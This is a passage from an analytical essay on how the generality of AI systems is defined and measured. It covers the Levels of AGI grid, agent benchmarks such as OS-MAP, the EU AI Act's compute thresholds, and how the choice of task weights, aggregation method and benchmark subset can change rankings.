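| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models on some tasks | None yet |
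| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The placements date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues call them approximate. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, even though it often got hands wrong. They added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users found it hard to write good prompts.

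From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as literate, fluent English speakers for a test of English writing. Few people could meet this standard across most tasks. An accountant who speaks one language and has never programmed would fall below the median translator, programmer and member of most other trades. On this scale, the accountant might be only an "emerging" general intelligence. Morris and colleagues accept that people are generally intelligent even though they perform unevenly across tasks.

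Morris and colleagues separated performance from generality mainly because earlier definitions of AGI had mixed them up. All nine definitions they reviewed stressed generality to some degree, but some set no standard of performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, for example, argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues replied that a model whose code and mathematics are unreliable does not yet perform well enough to count as AGI, however general it is.

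People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may agree about what a system can do but differ over which level of the grid counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition fits Emerging AGI. Many others fit Competent AGI, including that of Shane Legg, who co-wrote both the grid and the universal intelligence measure. OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is closer to Exceptional AGI.

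Morris and colleagues also wanted levels that policymakers could connect to particular risks, as they do with the levels of driving automation. They associate Expert AGI with job losses across many industries and the two highest levels of AGI with most of the extreme risks.

### General at one level and narrow at the next

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold". A system's generality therefore depends on where the evaluator sets that threshold.

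Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally important tasks. System R scores at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on ten tasks, the 70th on 85 and the 20th on five. System T scores above the 99th percentile on ten tasks and at the 20th on the other 90.

| System | Tasks at or above the 50th percentile | Tasks at or above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| R | 95 | 10 |
| T | 10 | 10 |
| R after improving equally on every task | 100 | 95 |

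R is general at the 50th percentile and narrow at the 90th, so it belongs in the grid under both Competent AGI and Expert Narrow AI. T is Exceptional Narrow AI, so the grid can separate R, a weaker generalist, from T, a strong specialist. But an evaluator who looked only at the 90th percentile would count the same number of tasks for R and T.

The last row shows that this kind of generality depends on performance. If human scores follow a normal distribution and R improves by 0.9 of a standard deviation on every task, its range at the 90th percentile rises from ten tasks to 95. A separate measure of breadth would stay the same, because R improves equally on every task.

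Language models had a split position in the original grid, like R's. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, so the models appear in both columns. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers list these mixed levels in a model's documentation, which would give users more information than a single label.

The grid also doesn't specify how many tasks a general system must handle. Morris and colleagues first require a level of performance on "most" cognitive tasks. Later they say that passing the majority of a future benchmark would be enough for practical purposes, but also that the required share will probably be very high, though below 100 per cent. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't is enough to show that it is not AGI at that level. A system that passes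 60 per cent of the tasks therefore meets the majority rule but probably misses the higher one, while a system that passes 95 per cent could meet both and still not count as AGI at that level if people can typically do the tasks it fails.

"Levels of AGI", which places AI systems on a grid of performance and generality, does not propose a benchmark, because choosing the tasks would require many more people and disciplines. Burnell and colleagues call the grid a first step, and their profiles of ten cognitive faculties are partly an attempt to supply what it lacks.

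### More than two degrees of generality

A system that does 40 of 100 tasks well doesn't clearly fit either the narrow or the general column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to treating generality as binary. They argue that forecasting an agent's impact requires finer distinctions, and propose five levels of generality above zero.

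| Level | What the agent can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Operate successfully in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Operate successfully in the majority of human cognitive domains | None given |
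| G.5 | Carry out all human cognitive tasks in all domains | None given |

Besides generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's autonomy, goal complexity, and efficacy, which is how far the agent can affect its surroundings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets a higher grade than ChatGPT-3.5 on all three but the same grade for generality. This is encouraging, since a measure of breadth should not rise just because a system becomes more powerful.

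None of the four scales grades how well an agent does its tasks compared with people. They set the standard of performance only through the words "master" and "successfully", without specifying a percentile. ChatGPT-3.5 might qualify for G.4 if success means matching an unskilled person, but it might not even qualify for G.1 if success means reaching the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues at least state the threshold their verdict depends on.

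G.3 is also very wide. If there are 100 cognitive domains, an agent that handles three and one that handles 49 both belong there. The lower levels raise the same problem as Atari-57. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, which suggests G.2, but it trained a separate network for each game. The algorithm might therefore be G.2 while each trained network is G.1.

Other schemes divide the generality axis differently. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the performance levels of Morris and colleagues and adds a "broad" column, between narrow and general, for diverse tasks across multiple domains. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) instead sets minimum scores for generality, which rise from 0.3 through 0.5 and 0.9 to 1, and pairs them with minimum scores for autonomy. Numerical thresholds are easier to check than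 words such as "mastery", but someone still has to choose the tasks used to compute the score. Because each level combines several requirements, a low level might mean that a system is narrow or only that it needs a lot of supervision.

### A grid for agents that use computers

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-axis idea to agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. The benchmark has 416 tasks in 15 applications. A program decides whether the agent succeeded by checking the computer's final state, so the task results do not depend on opinion.

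One axis has five levels of automation, modelled on those for self-driving cars:

- L1: the user dictates each step.
- L2: the user states a goal, and the agent plans the steps under predictable conditions.
- L3: the agent also copes with surprises, such as unexpected pop-ups.
- L4: the agent coordinates several goals, applications and tools.
- L5: the agent anticipates what the user needs and acts without instructions. The benchmark has no tasks at this level.

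The other axis has three scopes. An S1 agent handles one scenario, such as managing a calendar. An S2 agent handles several scenarios in one domain, such as work. An S3 agent does so in most or all of six domains: work, study, life services, entertainment, creative production and system management. Chen and colleagues divided these domains into 45 scenarios, using surveys of what people do with their devices. But 255 of the tasks come from OSWorld, an older benchmark, so the mix of tasks only partly reflects those surveys.

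| Success rate | L1 (25 tasks) | L2 (234) | L3 (115) | L4 (42) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 10.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B, trained to operate screens | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o planning, with a smaller model to control the mouse | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0% | 11.5% |
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% | 71.9% |

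Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. The more lasting problem is that Chen and colleagues report success rates only by automation level, not by scope or for individual cells of the grid, so the experiment does not measure the generality axis.

They instead placed agents on the grid by judgement, which they describe as subjective, using published results, product descriptions and their own experience. They credit general-purpose models such as GPT with strong generalisation because these models can make a plan in almost any scenario, even though they define generality as the range of tasks on which an agent meets a performance threshold. GPT-4o working alone succeeded on only about eight tasks, which could cover at most eight of the 45 scenarios. These results do not show that it can act in a wide range of scenarios, though it may be able to plan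 for them.

The benchmark would also need more tasks to fill in the grid. It has 42 tasks at L4, fewer than the number of scenarios, so even an agent that solved all of them would be untested in some scenarios at that level.

Chen and colleagues call the automation axis "performance", but it is closer to difficulty, since it grades how much of the work a task leaves to the agent. The success rates at each level therefore form a rough agent characteristic curve. If the four tested levels count as equal steps in difficulty, a new calculation gives UI-TARS a normalised generality of 0.74 and people 0.39. UI-TARS scores higher because its success rate falls almost to zero after L2, whereas people still succeed on more than half of the L4 tasks. Normalised generality does not measure breadth across the six domains, and it would be badly misleading without the success rates.

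### The legal test of generality

The European Union's AI Act also combines the two axes. Its definition of a general-purpose model requires both "significant generality" and competence (quoted in full in Open Future, 2025). A model that does many things badly should fail this test, and so should one that does only one thing, however well. But the definition does not specify how many tasks are enough or what counts as competent.

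The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) classify models by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and type of output. Under the indicative criterion in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model above the threshold may lack significant generality, and one below it may have it.

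PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission chose compute partly because providers can estimate it easily. This helps companies tell whether the law applies to them. But compute measures what went into a model, not what the model can do. Training a weather model and training a chatbot could use the same amount of compute. The output criterion is meant to separate such cases, and the guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a task that would probably keep a model out of scope. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that "significant generality" remains undefined, so borderline cases have no firm test.

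The draft also set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison, *EU Commission* (2025). A language model trained with 5 × 10^22 operations would have met the draft criterion but not the final one, with no change in its abilities.

The guidelines set the 10^23 threshold, but the Act itself sets a higher one of 10^25 operations. Above that, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks, which the guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe as specific to the most advanced models. Compute is therefore a proxy for breadth at the lower threshold and for a high level of capability at the higher one, so a regulator who knows only the compute can't tell which of the two has increased.

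The Commission's Joint Research Centre has explored more direct measures. In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) announced six external studies, with separate ones on compute thresholds, on categorising general-purpose models and on identifying high-impact capabilities. The categorisation study is the one by Burden and colleagues, who proposed the merged domain score. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, which presents the same method, names its four domains:

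- attention and scan
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Burden and colleagues tried the method on existing models and recommended how to choose a threshold. The method would test abilities directly, which measuring compute can't do, but the merged score still mixes breadth with performance. The study does not necessarily represent the Commission's position, and the 2025 guidelines still rely on compute and output type.

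### The AGI claims of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 amid claims that it began an AGI era. In a headline, TNW called the model's 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 "OpenAI's AGI number". That score is mainly evidence of performance. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on nearly every level. This would make it at least Competent at one family of games on the Levels of AGI grid.

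The best argument for counting the score towards generality is that the games test the ability to learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues consider essential to a general system. But they also want a benchmark to include language, mathematics, social intelligence and creativity, so success in the games supports only one part of a claim to generality.

ARC Prize's reservation that the games leave out open-ended innovation is mainly about breadth, while TNW's complaint about the harness is about performance, because Astra scored much lower without the adapter. ARC Prize's reservation would still apply even if everyone accepted the higher score.

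Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for AGI that test much of what the games leave out: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues, who discuss these tasks, would not require the cooking because they exclude physical tasks. They also doubt that passing all five would be enough.

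In June, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) had already analysed the similar claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under Levels of AGI, the ten-domain definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's definition based on learning. It could not be settled under economic definitions without evidence that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones both selected and applied the definitions, so the analysis has had no independent check. But the difference between "many" and "most" tasks is real, because a system can beat people at many tasks and still fail at most of the others.

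Aguilera Briones also asks who writes a definition and who benefits from the verdict. Google DeepMind builds the kind of systems its own grid classifies. That is a good reason for someone else to choose the tasks and grade the results, though it does not make the grid wrong.

Ethan Mollick's informal test of Claude Fable 5.2 in November came closer to applying the grid. His standard for AGI, matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, is very similar to Competent AGI, which requires reaching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. His label, "Jagged AGI", also fits the grid, because a system can be Competent overall while doing badly on a minority of tasks. But he tried only a handful of projects, too few to establish what share of intellectual tasks done on a computer Fable would do as well as an expert.

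## How the verdict depends on the measure and on the task set

Even if Mollick had tried hundreds of projects, he would still have had to choose which to include and how to combine the results. Either choice can change which system looks most general. The effect of the measure is easiest to see with invented agents, because we can keep their results fixed while changing the measure.

### One set of results, five measures

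Suppose a test has four domains, with one task at each of five difficulty levels in every domain. Four agents take it:

- W solves levels 1 and 2 in every domain.
- T solves only levels 4 and 5, in every domain.
- U solves levels 1 to 4 in one domain, levels 1 and 2 in two others, and nothing in the last.
- S solves everything in two domains and nothing in the other two.

| Measure | W | T | U | S |
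|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Normalised generality | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Geometric mean across domains | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of domains at 0.4 or better | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Share of domains at 0.8 or better | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

S comes first on the average because it solves ten tasks and the others solve eight.

W and T have the same score in every domain, so any measure calculated from domain scores alone gives them the same result. Normalised generality, which rescales the spread of successes over difficulty, puts them at opposite ends of its scale. They would swap places, as A and D did earlier, if the evaluator based difficulty on the results of agents like T.

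U scores higher than S on normalised generality because its success falls as tasks get harder, from three domains in four at the easy levels to one in four at levels 3 and 4, while S solves half the tasks at every level. The geometric mean is zero for both systems, because a single zero score makes it zero, even though U has one zero and S has two. A floor on the scores, like the one Fourati uses, breaks this tie. U then scores about twice as high as S with a floor of 0.01 and 19 times as high with a floor of a millionth.

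The two coverage figures rank the systems in opposite orders because W and T score exactly 0.4 in every domain. If the pass mark rises from 0.4 to 0.41, their coverage drops from 100 per cent to zero. S covers half the domains at any pass mark, since it scores 1 in those and 0 in the rest. The lower pass mark suits a user who needs basic help with everything, and the higher one suits a user who needs work done without supervision.

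None of these figures measures generality in the third sense, success on unseen task families, because the results don't list what the agents trained on.

### Counting a task twice

Changing the mix of tasks affects some agents more than others. If the evaluator adds a copy of a domain that S has mastered, S's average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the evaluator instead copies a domain that S fails, S's average falls to 0.4. W and T stay at 0.4 in both cases, because an agent with equal scores in every domain has the same average however the domains are weighted.

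*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which adding task 3b, a minor variant of task 3a, reverses a ranking.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3a | Task 3b | Average without 3b | Average with 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Agent A goes from first to last and agent C from last to first, although the new task reveals almost nothing new about either.

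Real benchmarks contain similar overlaps. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues point out in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that two of the 19 tasks in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a test of image models, use the same pictures. They also note that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, a popular language benchmark, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. A model that compares texts well would look broadly good at language.

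### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which removes the effect of exact copies. It takes the task weights from an imaginary game between two players. One player chooses a mix of agents to get a high score, and the other chooses a mix of tasks to keep the score low. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. An agent's Nash average is its average score under the equilibrium task weights. When a game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly. If somebody adds an exact copy of a task, the two copies share the original's weight and every agent's Nash average stays the same.

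Adding a near-copy of a task can also leave the Nash averages unchanged. In a new calculation for agents A, B and C, the equilibrium gives task 1 a weight of 0.70, task 3a a weight of 0.30 and task 2 a weight of zero. A and C both get a Nash average of 85.06, and B gets 85. Adding task 3b doesn't change these averages, because its weight is zero. Calling the three agents almost equal seems more sensible than either ranking by plain average.

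But the example also shows a drawback of the method. Agent A beats agent C by 19 points on task 2, and this has no effect on their Nash averages. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects more generally that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks when plenty of data is available. It adds that a method that ignores copies gives evaluators no way to make an important task count for more.

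The weights can also shift abruptly. If agent B scored 0.3 points more on each of the original three tasks, the weights would change from 0.70, 0 and 0.30 to about 0.32, 0.30 and 0.38. A and B would tie for first, and C would drop to third. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the data can cause such jumps. They also warn that the weights depend on which agents take part, and that users may have good reasons to disagree with them.

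"Re-evaluating Evaluation" applied Nash averaging to published results for 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting a human player as one of the agents. The human tied for first place with the best programs. The paper concludes that programs had seemed better than people only because the benchmark contains too many games that suit programs.

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, though that conclusion was reasonable in 2018. Every agent in the equilibrium mix gets the same Nash average, so the result shows only that the human belonged in the mix. The human must have done well on some games where the programs did badly, which was already clear from games such as Montezuma's Revenge. The scores also depended on the pool of agents, because the best and worst results in each game set its scale. Agent57 later beat the human reference on all 57 games, so it would outscore that reference under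 any set of weights.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a more general rediscovery of maximal lotteries, a voting method. It presents another rating method whose ratings don't change when copies are added to the data, and argues that this property lets evaluators include all their data without first deciding which tasks overlap. This is useful for language models, which people test on a very wide range of prompts.

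### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks can affect a ranking in ways other than overlap. Dehghani and colleagues call it a "benchmark lottery" when a method wins because it happens to suit the tasks researchers have settled on. They tested this by ranking the same models on different subsets of well-known benchmarks.

SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. When Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 models on each set of four, they got six different winners and nearly 60 different orders for the top three. Most of the models were variants of one design, the transformer, so their scores were probably close enough for small differences to change the order. Even so, about 50 of the models never came first.

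The results for VTAB are more worrying because the 32 image models differed more. Dehghani and colleagues compared the ranking on each task with the overall ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average was about 0.60, so a typical task puts about four in five pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. For some tasks the correlation was negative. A different model won each of the three categories of task: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and scene structure.

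For seven learning methods compared on 46 Atari games, the ranking on a single game had an average correlation of about 0.49 with the ranking by median score. In the Long Range Arena, a benchmark with very long inputs, dropping a single task changed the winner in two of the four reported cases.

Dehghani and colleagues also object that one bad result can ruin a model's chances, so averaging favours well-rounded models, which practitioners may not need. Fourati makes nearly the opposite complaint, that averaging lets a model hide a complete failure. The example of the four invented agents supports his complaint, because S has the highest average despite failing half the domains. A measure of breadth is meant to favour well-rounded models, and the plain average doesn't favour them enough.

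### Five games instead of 57

Sometimes researchers choose a subset of games to save money. *Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) estimates that reproducing one full run of Agent57 would cost about $31,000 to $110,000 in rented computing. Before that paper, there was no standard subset. For example, the first DQN paper used seven games, and a later paper on A3C used five of them.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the five games that best predict an algorithm's median score on the full set. They collected published results for 62 algorithms and put the scores on a logarithmic scale so that a few very large scores would not dominate. For every possible set of five games, they fitted a weighted sum of the five scores to the median, then kept the set with the smallest error on algorithms left out of the fitting. That set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and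 Q*bert.

| Games used | Variation in the median explained | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game alone | 86% | 27% |
| Atari-5 | 98% | 10% |
| Atari-10 | 99% | 7% |
| The seven games in the first DQN paper | 76% | 39% |

A single well-chosen game predicted the median Atari-57 score better than the seven games DQN's developers had used. This is possible because many Atari games reward the same abilities. Scores in Alien and Ms. Pacman, which have very similar rules, had the highest correlation of any pair. Atari-57 therefore contains far fewer than 57 independent tests of an algorithm.

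The true errors may be somewhat larger than these figures. Aitchison and colleagues searched millions of sets for the one that fitted best, and some of the 62 algorithms were different configurations of the same method. When they tried Atari-5 on four algorithms from a newer paper, the estimates were between 13 and 26 per cent too low, though the ranking was correct except that two algorithms were swapped. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that different test settings caused most of the error.

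Atari-5 is an efficient way to estimate an algorithm's median score, but it is a poor test of breadth. The median is insensitive to an algorithm's worst games, and Atari-5 was especially bad at predicting scores on games where rewards are hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Venture. These games separated Agent57 from its rivals. Atari-5 estimates a median of 2,091 per cent for MuZero and 1,817 per cent for Agent57, close to the true medians in the data set of 2,041 and 1,975, but these estimates don't show that MuZero failed at Venture. Aitchison and colleagues recommend reporting the hard games separately if they matter, which they do for any claim of generality.

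Testing on any subset of games has a provable limit. If an algorithm improves only at a game outside the subset, its score on the subset can't rise. So however well a subset predicts the performance of today's algorithms, its score won't reflect developers' progress on a weakness that the subset doesn't cover.

### Sampling tasks for newer agents

Evaluating language-model agents is expensive too. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways of choosing a small set of tasks that ranks agents in the same order as the full benchmark. A greedy method, which uses earlier agents' results to pick the most informative tasks, achieved an average rank correlation of 0.99 on Terminal-Bench, but its worst results were 0.48 on SciCode and 0.56 on Online Mind2Web. The paper attributes these worst results to overfitting, since the method had chosen tasks that suited the earlier agents and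 the new agents were different.

A strategy that relies on tasks of intermediate difficulty was more dependable. It had the best or joint best average correlation on five of the eight benchmarks and came within 0.01 of the best on the other three. But leaving out the easiest and hardest tasks, as test designers often do, removes the evidence needed to measure generality across difficulty. If an evaluator kept only the level 3 tasks from the four-domain test, W and T would both score zero, and nobody could tell that one solves the easy tasks and the other the hard ones.

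*Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) likewise treats the choice of data sets as a search for a small benchmark that preserves the original ranking. The smaller benchmark saves money, but it also preserves any bias in the original. If the full benchmark counts one skill seven times, a smaller one that reproduces its ranking will favour the same models.

Chojecki suggests choosing tests that lie as far apart as possible in a mathematical space of test suites, so that each one adds new information. This aim suits measuring breadth better, but nobody has yet shown how to calculate those distances for real benchmarks.

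### Diverse benchmarks have unstable rankings

Making a benchmark's tasks as different as possible could reduce any problems caused by overlap, but it also makes rankings less stable, as Zhang and Hardt (2024) found in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*.

They treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote and the models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores. Others use only each task's ranking of the models, usually by calculating how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. For benchmarks based on rankings, they apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting in 1950. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule for combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

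- It produces an overall ranking for every possible pattern of results.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the outcome.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, whatever other models are in the test.

Benchmarks that count wins break the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models. From best to worst, four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Across all nine tasks, models 1 and 2 each have ten pairwise wins and model 3 has seven.

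A fourth model now joins the comparison and does worse than model 2 on all nine tasks. Model 2 gains nine wins, while model 1 gains only six because it loses to the new model on three tasks. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives model 1 a total of 17, but the rankings add up to 16.) Adding a weaker model broke the tie between models 1 and 2, even though their own results did not change.

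Averages of scores have a similar weakness, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. Suppose model X scores 90 on one yes-or-no test and 60 on another, while model Y scores 70 and 75. X has the higher average, 75 to 72.5. If somebody replaces half the answers in the first test's key with coin flips, each model's score on that test moves halfway towards 50, so X gets 70 and Y gets 60. X is still better on the first test, but Y now has the higher average, 67.5 to 65, because the noise halved the gap on the first test and so reduced that test's influence on the average.

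Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. Their measure of diversity is 0 when the models rank in the same order on every task and approaches 1 when the rankings look random. Sensitivity is the most that irrelevant changes, such as added noise or extra models, can alter the overall ranking. In both groups, the more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive.

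No existing benchmark achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between two artificial extremes. A benchmark that repeats one task is perfectly stable but has no diversity, while a benchmark of random rankings is as diverse as possible but highly unstable. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024) is a software package that lets evaluators measure the diversity and stability of their own benchmarks.

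The finding matters a great deal for generality, because showing breadth requires varied tasks. But it describes a worst case, since Zhang and Hardt search for the benchmark changes that do the most damage. Ordinary changes may do much less.

Diversity in this sense depends on the models as well as the tasks. If every agent were like W, solving everything up to its own level of difficulty in every domain, all the domains would rank the agents in the same order. The benchmark would then have zero diversity and a perfectly stable ranking, even if the domains were as different as cooking and algebra. An unstable ranking is therefore partly a sign that the models have different strengths and that no single order describes them well.

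### Ranking by majority vote

Another way to use voting is to compare two models at a time and let the majority decide. This satisfies Arrow's condition about other models, since a third model can't affect a vote between two. But the results may not form a ranking.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such cases in *Beyond Arrow* using HELM MMLU, which records several metrics for 23 language models in 57 academic subjects. In formal logic, they compared three models on accuracy, response time and length of output, with shorter being better. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Whichever model the evaluator puts first, another model beats it on two of the three metrics.

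They found a cycle of this kind in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many combinations of metrics to find these cycles, so the figure doesn't mean that most comparisons end in one. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but it again lets an irrelevant model change the order of the others. On high school world history, adding Llama 2, the least accurate model in the comparison, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus near the top of the table. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects.

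Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic than these figures suggest. Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible pattern of votes, but real metrics don't produce every pattern. Majority voting gives a proper ranking if, for example, the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed favouring the small end, accuracy the large end, and value for money the middle. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested, about 41 per cent.

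In that experiment the voters are metrics such as accuracy and speed. An evaluator interested in breadth would use domains as the voters instead, which the same theory allows. Voting by domain has two drawbacks. It ignores the size of a win, so W and S tie at two domains each, although S wins its domains by 0.6 and W wins its own by only 0.4. Copying a domain also gives it a second vote, which would break the tie in favour of whichever agent is better at that domain.

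### Which remedies work

Stating the weights is the simplest remedy and probably the most useful. Every benchmark has weights, even if they only reflect how many tasks of each kind somebody collected, just as the choice of reference machine sets the weights in universal intelligence. In the example of agents A, B and C, an evaluator who recognises tasks 3a and 3b as variants can give each half the weight of a full task. The averages become 86.2, 84.8 and 83.8, which restores the original order without ignoring task 2. Dehghani and colleagues mention a version of this for VTAB that averages within each group of tasks before averaging across groups. Somebody has to decide which tasks belong together, but readers can see that decision and dispute it.

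Once the weights are explicit, the evaluator can also vary them. Suppose each of the four domains can count for 10 to 40 per cent of the total. S's average could then range from 0.2 to 0.8 and U's from 0.28 to 0.52, while W's and T's would stay at 0.4. The width of a system's range is a rough measure of how unevenly it performs across domains. Reporting the ranges would also show readers that S's lead in the original table depends on the weights.

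Aggregation that ignores copies is effective against the problem it was designed for, and it suits large, open collections of tasks in which nobody can check for overlap. Nash averaging also puts weight on tasks that the strongest agents find hard, which makes it difficult to hide a neglected domain. But its weights are unstable, so it seems better as a check on a ranking with stated weights than as a replacement. If the two disagree, the evaluator should look for overlapping tasks.

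Reporting several measures helps most when they respond to different things. Coverage at 0.4 and the geometric mean both rank W and T first among the four agents, so publishing both adds little. Normalised generality, an average, and coverage at both a low and a high pass mark would together distinguish all four.

Several measures usually won't produce a single ranking, and evaluators shouldn't force one. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) questions the usual practice of merging several criteria into one complete order, given Arrow's theorem. A partial ranking places one agent above another only when the first does at least as well on every measure. Of the six pairs among W, T, U and S, only W and T can be ranked this way, with W above T on the basis of all five measures. For the other five pairs, someone has to decide which measure matters more for the evaluation's purpose.

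No remedy of this kind can make up for a missing domain, because each uses only the results the evaluator already has. If the test had included only the two domains S has mastered, S would have a perfect average, a perfect geometric mean and full coverage at every pass mark.
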